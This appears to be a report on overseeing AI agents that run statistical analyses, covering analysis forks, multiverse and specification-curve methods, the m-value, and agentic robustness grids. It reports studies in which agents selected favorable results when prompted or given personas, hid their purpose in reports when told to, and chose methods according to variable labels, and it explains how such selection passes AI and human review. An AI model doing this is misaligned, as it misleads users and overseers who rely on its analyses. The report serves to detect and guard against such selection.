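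The choice of how to estimate standard errors influenced the agents' verdicts on referee bias more than any other fork. This choice affects whether a result is statistically significant but usually leaves the estimated effect unchanged. In tests on analyses not used to fit the statistical model, the forks together explained 29% of the variance in verdicts but only 8% of the variance in the size of the estimated effect.

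ForkSCOPE's viewer shows how much each fork contributes to the variation, but hides the direction in which each option moves the result to make it harder for a reviewer to choose options based on the results they produce. Anyone who relies on the result, such as the hospital's manager, eventually needs to know how each option changes it.

### Showing people the paths an agent did not take

Users rarely ask about alternatives they cannot see. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school group. The agent assumes all the children live in the state and finds a price that is correct for residents. The teacher checks the price against the website, buys the tickets and has to pay a surcharge on arrival. After the agent finishes, an Agentic Path Map displays the other choices the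 agent could have made and what each would have led to. The agent can work without interruptions, and the user can still correct its assumptions.

The researchers tested such a display on 48 people who knew some statistics. Each participant looked at two questions whose answers ranged from negative to positive depending on the analysis, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question, they saw a single analysis with either the most negative or the most positive result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses in a grid that showed which choices led to which result. Participants gave an estimate before and after seeing the analyses.

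The main measure was how far people moved from their first estimate toward the extreme result, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. Seeing several analyses lowered this by 0.28. People who saw several also spent over two minutes longer on the results and found the task more demanding. Nine analyses seemed to help slightly more than three, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on, so a few well-chosen alternatives may be enough.

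This is encouraging, but the comparison favored the display. The single analysis was always extreme, whereas an agent's first answer will often be near the middle. The set of three always included the median, so it is unsurprising that participants who saw it ended up closer to the median. Experts also wrote the alternative analyses in advance, so the study doesn't show whether an agent can produce good ones.

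Seeing several conflicting analyses instead of one also hardly changed how certain participants were, widening the range of values they considered plausible only very slightly. An overseer who presents conflicting results should therefore explain in words that the data do not settle the question.

When the researchers asked people without the display what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model that the agent had not used. An overseer therefore cannot count on readers of a single report to think of the analysis choice that would reverse its conclusion.

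### Where attribution goes wrong

In the hospital example, one fork explains 98% of the variance, and the trading-volume question in the 150-agent pilot was nearly as clear. Often no single fork stands out. Alizadeh and colleagues tested how well 15 important decisions, such as the choice of survey question and estimator, explained the variation in estimates in the immigration study. The decisions explained 16% of the variance for Codex but only 0.2% for Claude Code. The researchers suspect that the rest came from small details of data preparation and implementation.

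Faulty labels could also make a decision that matters a great deal appear to explain nothing. The researchers identified most of the agents' choices by automatically matching patterns in the code and output, and they call the results approximate. According to the paper, Claude Code's main model usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow, but no Claude Code model is automatically labeled as containing both.

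When a language model assigns the labels, they too can vary from run to run. When Balaji and colleagues changed the model that matched code to text, the share of silent decisions roughly doubled, and they do not know which figure is closer to the truth. Ten repetitions of the grouping step, five on each of two fixed lists of options, produced between about 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build of the map also appeared in a second build. Human raters noticed that some forks combined two questions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness. A single AI auditor rated the analytical options for each paper once, so nobody knows how much the ratings would change a second time. Before acting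 on a fork, an overseer should at least read the source lines from several runs on each side of it.

With too few runs, an irrelevant fork can look decisive. In 12 runs, a choice between two options that has no effect will still explain a third or more of the variance about one time in 20, so someone who examines 20 such forks should expect to find one that does. In the immigration study, the 15 decisions explained 20% of the variance between teams across 71 human teams, but about 81% in a sample of 20 teams. Even with 204 analyses, the forks in ForkSCOPE explained 49% of the variance in verdicts in the data used to fit the statistical model, compared with 29% in new data.

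Choices can also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one affects the conclusion. If every run by one model counts the wait from referral and also removes outliers, the table of results cannot separate the effects of those two choices. The soccer runs came from five prompts, some of which encouraged the agent to find support for the hypothesis, so a fork may predict the verdict partly because the prompt influenced both.

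Finally, forks can interact. Suppose two forks have two options each, all four combinations are equally common, and the estimate is +1 when the options match and −1 when they do not. Neither fork explains any of the variance by itself, but together they explain all of it. Real data are rarely this extreme, but Miao and colleagues found a milder version in 4,392 specifications for the immigration question. No single choice separated the positive estimates from the negative ones. But when given one specification of each kind, a statistical model that used all the choices ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high, since specifications from the same run tend to resemble each other.

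Because choices in a program can interact, changing a line in one run's program may not be enough to measure how much a fork matters. In the retail chain's data, filling in shop D's missing figure lowers the estimate by 2.00 in a program that compares this month's sales, but by only 0.17 in one that compares the change since last month. The overseer should therefore make the same change in several programs that differ in their other choices.

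## Checking whether the reported result was selected

To trace a disagreement between runs to a decision in the analysis, an overseer needs the code from every run. An overseer who commissioned the runs has that code, but one who receives only a finished analysis cannot tell how many other runs the sender discarded.

Rerunning an agent until it produces the desired result costs little. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, 10% of the neutral-prompt Claude Code runs supported the hypothesis. At that rate, someone who wants a supportive report needs ten attempts on average and has a 90% chance of getting one within 22. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 22 attempts would cost $37. Hiring 22 analysts would cost far more, and some of them might reveal that results were discarded.

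A report selected from several runs can pass every check on a single run. Its code reruns, its numbers match, and its transcript contains no discarded results, because those are in the transcripts of the other runs. More researchers are also able to select results this way. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March, found that 20% had adopted coding agents. The share is probably higher now.

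Selection can also happen inside one run, when the agent fits many models and reports the one that suits an instruction or a belief.

### Instructions to find support

Bertran and colleagues measured how far a prompt can steer the answer. They ran agents 4,946 times on three questions: whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that better match their declared ideology. The agents used four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each agent received one of five prompts:

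| Prompt | What it told the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| Favorable | The hypothesis is true, but keep to sound practice | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively and lead with the most supportive defensible result | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, by whatever means, without mentioning the purpose in the report | 57% |

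The auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It read each full transcript and scored the analysis on 13 criteria, such as whether it estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The results of the runs that passed still varied widely, and on the TV news question the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

The strongly confirmation-seeking prompt raised the share of runs that found the hypothesis "supported" by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 points for programming, compared with the skeptical prompt. The audit narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. Most of the prompt's effect came from the instruction to search, since verdicts under the skeptical and favorable prompts differed only modestly.

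The audit caught many of the runs that followed that instruction. But 43% of the runs with the most extreme prompt passed, so a determined user would need about 2.3 attempts (1/0.43) on average to get a report that passes. The auditor also had the whole transcript, and a journal that sees only the report would probably catch fewer. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models under audit, its low failure rate of 18% could reflect either better work or a lenient auditor.

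Few people would ask for support by whatever means, but many might begin a request with "I want to show that". Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this wording on simulated prices from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They built in an average price rise of 4.17% by the end of the period, so they knew the right answer. They collected 2,160 responses from 14 models, half of them on a copy of the data relabeled as retail stores. With a neutral request, the better models found a price rise. When the user wanted to show that hospitals had not raised prices, the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply toward zero.

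Allen and Peterson conclude that the models that are most accurate under a neutral request are often the easiest to sway. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that estimates shift at all. For each hospital department, they divide the change in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. Three of the six departments had no true effect, so an accurate model's neutral estimate there is close to zero, and a tiny change gives a large ratio. The measure may therefore exaggerate how much accurate models' estimates change.

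### A belief without an instruction

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief is enough on its own. They wrote two opposing personas for each of four questions on which researchers disagree, about the effects of immigration on attitudes to welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. One immigration persona, for example, favored much tougher laws and thought immigration undermines support for welfare, while the other favored looser laws and thought it does not. Both had to analyze the data rigorously but did not have to reach a particular result.

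The experiment used 160 Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6, with 20 agents per persona. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end, it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

The two personas reported systematically different results on all four questions. For immigration, the average gap between their estimates was 0.020, or 2 percentage points in how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. Among 42 human teams with a known stance on immigration, the gap was 0.028. The agents' gap in z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) was much larger than the human one, at 5.7 compared with 0.6.

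The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with attitudes to welfare. The personas' results still differed, with a gap of 0.008. A gap also remained when the researchers switched to Codex with GPT-5.4, and when they specified in advance which quantity to estimate.

The agents logged every model, so Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. The gap widened over the ten rounds as the agents explored different kinds of models, and widened again when they chose which result to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

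The logs also show how this happened. Two agents with opposite beliefs fitted nearly the same simple regression, and both found that more immigration went with less support for welfare. They then responded in different ways, either of which would look reasonable in a report. The agent with the anti-immigration persona recorded the result as a consistent finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them.

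Overall, agents tended to make analysis choices that favored their persona's view. Statistical models that measured immigration as the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the yearly inflow tended to give positive ones. The odds that an agent used the inflow were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration persona as with the anti-immigration one.

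### Reviewers passed most of the reports

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. Miao and colleagues then gave 40 of the analyses to human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, three per analysis, without telling them that an AI had done the work. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%).

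These rates are not comparable with the 67% that Bertran and colleagues report, because their auditor read full transcripts and two of their five prompts asked for a one-sided search. The reviewers in the persona experiment saw a short summary of one specification, after another AI agent had repaired any faulty standard errors. They judged whether a competent researcher could defend the specification, and were instructed not to penalize choices they would have made differently. None of them could see the other 99 models, so their approval shows that selected results can look sound.

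The AI reviewer also agreed with the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would agree about as often (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70). Miao and colleagues call the agreement moderate, using a statistic designed for cases where most verdicts are the same, but an overseer should not assume that an AI reviewer will object to the same analyses as an expert would. A second expert's approval also gives little protection if that expert worked with an agent, because experts tend to adopt an agent's choices.

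### Why the studies disagree about belief

The three studies that gave agents a belief found different effects. Miao and colleagues found that it changed the estimates, Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect, and Alizadeh and colleagues found none on the average estimate. Their designs differ in ways that could explain much of this:

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
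|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and no belief |
| Reminders of the belief | Before each of ten rounds | None | None |
| Written plan before any results | No | No | Yes |
| Quantity to estimate | Open in the main experiment | Fixed | Partly open |
| Main outcome | One chosen estimate per run | Verdict and p-value | All estimates in each run, and the verdict |

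The most important difference is probably when the agents saw results. Alizadeh and colleagues required a written plan before any analysis and told the agents to carry it out as written. This put their agents in much the same position as those in the first round of the persona experiment, when opposing beliefs made almost no difference. A belief seems to have most of its effect once the agent can look at a result, find it disappointing and try something else.

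Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which hides any preference about which one to report. They also compared agents given one belief with agents given none, which should produce a smaller difference than comparing agents given opposite beliefs. In the same project, human teams that favored restricting immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams, while both agents stayed between −0.007 and −0.008 with or without the belief.

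The gap in the persona experiment remained when the estimand was fixed, so fixing the estimand explains less than one might expect. Reminders may explain more. The persona prompt included instructions to recall the agent's perspective before every round and to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible. The favorable prompt from Bertran and colleagues included an instruction to be open about how weak the support was. This account fits all three results, but it remains a guess because no study has varied the reminders, the plan and the final choice separately.

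The disagreement matters less to an overseer than it seems. A user who mentions an opinion once and asks for a planned analysis probably does little harm, while repeated requests for revisions from a user with a strong opinion are much closer to the conditions of the ten-round experiment.

### Beliefs that nobody put in the prompt

An agent can also bring its own beliefs to the data. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) reports 1,800 runs in which only the labels in the data changed. In the medical task, four agents analyzed 20,000 synthetic patient records to decide whether an exposure, labeled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X", caused throat cancer. When asked beforehand, all four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

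The exposure really was harmful in the data, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. An agent could find this by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. If it also adjusted for later follow-up visits and medication, which could be consequences of the exposure, the effect shrank or disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a statistical model with these later variables in 6% of its alcohol runs and 66% of its vaccination runs. GLM-5.2 found harm in every alcohol run but in only 12% of its vaccination runs.

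Extra skepticism about a claim that vaccination causes throat cancer is sensible, but it does not justify adjusting for the wrong variables. A skeptical analyst could report the estimate of harm and add that it is probably wrong. Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and adjusting for the later variables made it falsely appear harmful. In that dataset, GLM-5.2 preferred those variables in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccination runs, the reverse of its earlier pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 never preferred them under either label, so the evidence that agents choose methods for the results they produce is suggestive and differs by model.

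More precise instructions narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2's alcohol and vaccination verdicts. The gap fell from 88 to 72 percentage points when the request specified the total causal effect, and to 54 when it also identified which variables came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same verdicts in the medical task regardless of the label, so an agent can have strong beliefs without letting them decide its analysis.

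An overseer can't detect this kind of selection by reading the user's prompt, but can test for it by replacing revealing column names with neutral ones, such as "exposure X", and running the agent again. The overseer must still give the agent the facts it needs to choose a method, such as when each variable was measured.

### The m-value

Even if a report doesn't show that its result was selected, an overseer can still check whether the result is unusual. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, which compares the reported result with the results of other plausible analyses of the same data. A p-value, by contrast, measures how often the same analysis of new data would give a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

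The two-sided m-value is:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

The doubling is needed because the report could be unusual in either direction. If only one direction matters and the overseer said so in advance, the m-value is the share in that tail, without doubling.

Suppose 40 sound analyses of a training scheme give these invented estimates of its effect on wages:

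| Estimated effect | −1% | 0% | +1% | +2% | +3% | +4% | +6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of analyses | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The scheme's provider reports a rise of 4%. Four of the 40 analyses (10%) gave a rise at least that large, so m = 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. If the provider had reported 6%, only one analysis would have been as high, so m would be 2 × 1/40 = 0.05. The 6% result could have a tiny p-value and still be the most favorable one available.

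Forty analyses are too few to estimate the m-value precisely. The standard error of a two-sided m-value is about 2√(q(1 − q)/K), where q is the share of analyses in the smaller tail and K is the number of independent analyses. For the 6% claim, it is 2√(0.025 × 0.975/40), or about 0.05, which is as large as the m-value.

### Sampling the other analyses with agents

Researchers rarely record every model they try, so the comparison set used to be hard to obtain. Miao and colleagues build it with agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

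1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyze the data and log every model they fit, whether or not they would report it.
3. AI reviewers discard models with major errors.
4. The overseer locates the reported result among those that remain.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed review. The whole set cost about $100 and can be reused for any report on the same question and data.

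The researchers used it to assess 897 results from the 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected if the results had been typical of the agents' models. Among statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

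### Other reasons for a small m-value

Selective reporting is one explanation for the 13.5%, but there are others. The agents' models were reviewed for major errors, while the human results only needed a usable z-statistic. Some of the extreme human results may be mistakes, such as standard errors that are too small. One of these results had a z-statistic of −12.2, which could come from selection or from ignoring that people in the same country resemble one another.

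The human teams also used methods that the agents did not, but about 80% of the human results came from types of model that the agents had also fitted. If 5% of those results were extreme, as expected, they would account for 4 of the 13.5 percentage points. Nearly half of the other human results (9.5/20) would then have to be extreme to account for the remaining 9.5 points. That seems high, so methods the agents did not use are probably only part of the explanation.

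The comparison set depends on how the agents produced it. They were prompted to vary the outcome, exposure, statistical method, sample, period, variable construction and controls, and not to settle on one method early. An odd model that an agent tried for variety therefore counts as much as one that most experts would choose. Giving more agents a persona with one particular belief would also move the whole distribution toward that belief.

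The z-statistics in the immigration set lean negative, with the central 95% running from −5.3 to 2.9. A human result of +3 would therefore count as extreme, but one of −5 would not, even though −5 is much further from zero.

Changing the agent made less difference. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 line. But only 13.5% had been flagged as below the line with the original set. If the same number were flagged both times, the 7% that changed sides would include about a quarter of those originally flagged. Codex also worked with the same seven kinds of choice, so its agreement cannot show whether those seven were well chosen.

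An unusual analysis may also be the best one. In the vaccination runs that Yang describes, GLM-5.2 chose the wrong adjustment 72% of the time, so a correct report would look unusual to an overseer who compared it with those final answers. A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask the sender why they chose that method, and a good answer should resolve the concern.

A large m-value doesn't rule out selection either, because the m-value detects extreme results and a convenient result is often not extreme. In the hospital example, four of the 12 runs found that waits rose by 2.2 days and two found that they fell by 1.2. Reporting the first result gives m = 2 × 4/12 = 0.67, and reporting the second gives m = 2 × 2/12 = 0.33. Neither value is low enough to raise suspicion, so a manager could pick whichever definition of waiting suits the hospital without being flagged.

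This check works better on a large collection of reports than on one, because an honest analyst will sometimes get a result in the tail by chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation when about 121 of 897 results fall in the tail and the expected number was 45, even allowing for results from the same team being related.

### What the sender should disclose

Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose the exact prompts behind an AI-generated analysis, just as they disclose code and data. This should include standing instructions and every follow-up message, because a neutral first request can be followed by ten requests to try again. The agent's report may not reveal what the agent was asked to do, since their most extreme prompt told the agent not to mention its purpose in the report.

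An overseer who has the prompt can give it to fresh agents and count how often they reach the reported verdict. If only two of 14 runs reach it, the request usually leads to a different answer. This doesn't prove that the sender selected the result, because a single honest run would reach the same verdict about 14% of the time. But if the same sender submits three unrelated reports, each with a verdict this rare, the chance that three single honest runs produced them all is 0.14³, or about 0.3%.

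The overseer can also have agents repeat the analysis using its documented method. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so details missing from the write-up had little influence on the result. The overseer cannot tell from this check whether the team chose its documented method because of the answer it gave.

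The sender should also fix the verdict rule before the first run and give it to the overseer. Otherwise, selection can change the verdict while leaving the estimates almost the same, as happened when an instruction to select favorable results reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts on immigration. In one of those runs, the agent stated its rule only after counting that 16 of 18 main effects were in the desired direction. The rule must also cover the whole set of runs, for example by requiring the same verdict in at least 12 of 14, because a rule that applies to each run separately still lets the sender choose which run to show.

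The complete list of runs is the most useful disclosure and the hardest to verify. It should include pilots, failed runs and runs stopped early, with the prompt for each. A sender who leaves out 21 runs can number the remaining one "1", and nothing in the list will look wrong. Agreeing on the number of runs in advance and having the agent software send its logs directly to the overseer would make it harder to leave runs out, but the sender could still experiment first on another account. When the decision is important and the data can be shared, the overseer should run the agents independently.

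## Testing a conclusion across the valid alternatives

Rerunning an agent reveals only the options it happens to choose. All 150 agents in the trading pilot fitted a trend line, so their results could not show what would happen with the relative changes that many human teams preferred. An overseer can instead list the defensible options, estimate every combination and see how often the conclusion holds. Psychologists developed this method, called multiverse analysis, before AI agents could analyze data.

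### How a multiverse analysis works

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the term in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed two studies by other researchers, who had reported that women's religiosity changes with fertility during the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The first study had 275 participants, and preparing its data involved five decisions:

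- which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five options)
- how to predict the start of the next period (two options)
- whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" count as single, count as in a relationship, or drop out (three options)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

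This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. removed 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to predict their next period. They then ran the original statistical test on each of the remaining 120 datasets.

The original researchers reported a p-value of 0.012 for the first study, but only 7 of the 120 combinations (6%) gave a p-value below 0.05. For the second study, which had 502 participants, they reported a p-value of 0.004, and 88 of the 210 combinations (42%) gave a p-value below 0.05. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternative options from other papers by the same research group, so these options are hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

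The results also show which decisions matter. In the second study, most of the significant results disappeared if women in the ambiguous dating category were counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question about relationships would have removed this decision and reduced the 120 combinations in the first study to 40. An overseer can sometimes remove a decision by asking whoever collected the data what a category means.

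Choosing a method before seeing the data stops analysts from picking the one that gives the result they want, but it does not replace this analysis. As Steegen et al. point out, it still produces only one result and leaves the alternatives untested.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a similar method with stricter rules for which specifications to include. Each must make theoretical sense, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. The analyst plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options used for each one below it, so a reader can see which options produce the high and low estimates.

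The method also tests all the specifications jointly. Because the specifications share the same data, the analyst cannot simply count the significant results. One solution is to shuffle the treatment among the participants, which removes any real effect, and run every specification again. After many shuffles, the analyst can count how often chance alone produces a set of results as strong as the real one. FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, an open-science glossary entry, lists the plot and inferential statistics as the main differences from a multiverse analysis. The joint test is less settled than the plot. The developers of an R package for specification curves hesitated to add the test because they were unsure when it is appropriate, according to the package's documentation on R-universe.

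### Agents that list, check and run the options

Listing and coding hundreds of specifications takes people a long time. Gao and Xiao developed a version in which AI agents do most of the work, called agentic multiverse analysis. It starts from a published paper with its data and code, and no agent checks its own work:

1. An agent records the paper's main claim, and a person reviews that record. Another agent then has to reproduce the published estimate to within 15%, or the process stops.
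2. An agent lists every plausible option for each decision, including options it suspects are wrong. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and judges the authors' own choices by the same standard. It also chooses the method for calculating p-values. Nobody has estimated an alternative specification yet, so the agent cannot base these decisions on the results.
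4. The same agent picks the four to eight most important decisions to vary and fixes every other decision at one option. The resulting grid usually has 100 to 250 specifications.
5. Another agent writes one script that estimates the whole grid. If a specification is impossible to estimate, the script must record the failure and may not substitute something similar.
6. A reviewing agent compares the script with the approved options and recomputes three random specifications. Serious errors go back for repair, and the results stay out of the report until none remain.

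Some options change the estimand. The rating agent labels these separately and excludes them when counting how often the conclusion holds. Trading volume in dollars and in shares would therefore need separate grids, because a disagreement between them would not show that either answer is fragile.

Across ten papers, the code review found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major problems. One agent had labeled an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomization test. Another had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist, but had let the real effect leak into it. Both mistakes would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agent caught them before a person looked at the code.

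A correction can also change the conclusion. For a paper about a policy that began on a single date, the joint test compared the real results with results for 172 false dates. Many of the false dates were so close to the real one that they contaminated the comparison. Moving them farther away made the result significant, lowering p from 0.09 to 0.035 on one version of the test and from 0.12 to 0.006 on the other. The correction was justified, but it came after the grid had run, so an overseer should see the results from before and after it.

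### Three measures of robustness

Gao and Xiao summarize each grid with three measures:

- The sign consistency rate is the share of specifications whose estimate has the same sign as the published one.
- The survival rate is the share that have the same sign and a p-value below 0.05 under the method chosen in advance.
- The invalidation rate of a decision is the difference between the highest and lowest survival rates among its options.

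In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The choice of definition therefore has an invalidation rate of 58 − 2 = 56 percentage points, so anyone who relies on the conclusion first needs a good reason to prefer the published definition.

The retail chain's data show how the invalidation rate can mislead. Suppose the agent reported that the new layout raised sales by 1.00. The four specifications give +1.00, −1.00, +0.17 and 0.00, so the sign consistency rate is 50%. With only eight shops, none of these estimates is statistically significant, so the survival rate is zero. Both decisions also have an invalidation rate of zero, because no option has any surviving specifications. But filling in shop D's missing figure still turns +1.00 into −1.00. An invalidation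 rate of zero can therefore mean either that a decision is harmless or that the conclusion fails whichever option the analyst chooses.

### Results for ten published papers

Gao and Xiao assessed ten unnamed papers from a leading management journal. The agents reproduced the main result of every paper and then estimated 1,755 specifications in total. The median cost was $56 per paper, with 3.2 hours of agent time. Papers D and F each have two figures because the researchers scored two outcomes or two analyses separately.

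| Paper | Specifications | Sign consistency | Survival | Important issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Clustering of standard errors |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Clustering of standard errors |
| D | 192 | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | Which outcome to study |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparison with units already treated |
| F | 96 / 74 | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
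| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and significance test |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Adjustment for earlier trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Apparent effect before the treatment |

Most estimates kept their direction, but many lost their statistical significance. Paper C's main result lost significance because the paper had clustered its standard errors at too fine a level. Correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150. For example, in a study that uses data on thousands of firms to measure the effect of a state law, firms in the same state share the law and the local economy, so they are not independent observations. Clustering the standard errors by state accounts for this and usually makes them larger. Paper C's median estimate was still about 1.2 times the published value, so its survival rate of 3% reflects weaker evidence for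 much the same effect.

Paper E has a more basic problem, because its published estimate came entirely from comparisons with already treated units. Those units are a poor baseline because the treatment may still be affecting them. Without those comparisons, 78% of the specifications gave an estimate with the opposite sign, although almost none of these estimates were significant.

A conclusion can also have a fairly high survival rate despite a serious flaw. Paper J's conclusion survived in 91 specifications, but 90 of these also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened. Something other than the treatment must have produced at least part of the result.

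Five of the ten papers made a specific claim about robustness or a diagnostic check that their own data did not support. One paper, for instance, claimed that clustering at the level of treatment made no difference, but with that clustering every main result lost significance. An overseer should rerun any robustness check that an agent's report mentions, since this takes much less work than running a full grid.

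These ten papers cannot show how robust published research is in general, because the researchers drew only five at random, all from a single year. They chose three others while still developing the method and two for their subject.

### A larger test on finance research

The same two researchers also published a much larger assessment, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, which covers 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. These are events, such as new laws, that affect some firms and not others. Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. The main measure is similar to the survival rate but uses a looser threshold, a p-value below 0.10.

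On average, 68% of a claim's specifications had the published sign, but only 25% also passed this threshold. For almost a quarter of the claims, no specification passed.

The difficulty of rebuilding the data explains part of this. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers and had to reconstruct the rest from databases, some of which have changed since the original analysis. They reproduced 83% of the main estimates when they had some of the authors' materials (15 of 18) and 39% when they did not. The process could continue after a failed reproduction, unlike in the assessment of ten papers. Claims that the agents reproduced held in 41% of specifications on average, compared with 14% for the others. If the reconstructed sample is wrong, every specification in the grid has the same error, so the 14% is weak evidence about those papers. An overseer who has the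 original data can avoid this problem.

Of 114 reproduced claims, 81% held under the original paper's specification with the significance test chosen for the grid. The average share that held fell to 64% with one decision changed, 57% with two and 47% with three or more. Robustness tables in published papers usually change one decision at a time, so they tend to make a result look sturdier than a full grid does.

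A single decision was enough to determine the result for 50 of the 306 claims. Each of these held in at least half of the specifications with one option and in at most 10% with another. One came from a paper on a law that states adopted in different years. The grid included three methods that avoid using states where the law was already in force as a baseline. The claim held in 100% of specifications with one method, 81% with another and 2% with the third. All three methods had passed the validity check, so discarding invalid methods would not have resolved the disagreement.

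The researchers acknowledge that they ran each paper only once, so they do not know how much the results would change if other agents repeated the work. They report a reliability of 0.93 from splitting each grid in half, but this measures consistency within a grid, not whether another agent would build the same grid. The code review required repairs for every critical error, but serious problems that first appeared in a later round could remain. It left 108 serious findings unresolved, 14 of which could change estimates.

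### Listing options compared with sampling runs

A few repeated runs are cheaper than a grid. At the price Miao and colleagues paid, 14 runs would cost about $24, compared with a median of $56 for a grid. A large sample can cost far more, as the $1,558 trading pilot did. Gao and Xiao stopped using large samples to assess papers because most of the additional agents rediscovered options that others had already found. These prices are only a rough guide because they come from different tasks.

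A grid is better than repeated runs at testing rare options. If an agent uses a method in only 2% of its runs, there is a 75% chance (0.98<sup>14</sup>) that none of 14 runs will use it. Once that method is in the grid, the script tests it with every compatible combination of the other options.

But a grid cannot show the effect of decisions it doesn't vary. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, the median paper involved 26 decisions, and the median grid varied only six. Even with two options each, 26 decisions would give about 67 million specifications (2<sup>26</sup>), so somebody has to choose which decisions to vary. Repeated runs can vary any decision, including small ones that nobody would think to list, such as how to break ties when sorting records.

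A grid also gives the agent or person who rates the options much more control over what counts than a sample of runs does. In a sample, the agents' habits determine how often each option appears, as they do in the comparison set for the m-value. To test how much the rater matters, Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, repeat the entire assessment of all ten papers. It reached the same overall verdict on six of them.

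Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of significance test. For the main outcome of Paper D, the survival rate was 78% in the original assessment and zero in the repetition, because the second model judged that there were too few treated units for any p-value to be informative. For Paper H, the rate was zero in the original assessment and 38% in the repetition. The original test redrew the random assignment of the treatment, while the second model preferred a method designed for data with few clusters. A third model agreed with the second on Paper H but endorsed none of the available tests for Papers A and D.

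The fourth disagreement arose because the two lists of options differed. The original grid for Paper I adjusted every specification for trends that already differed between the groups. The second model never proposed this adjustment, and its grid had a survival rate of 46%, compared with 10% for the original.

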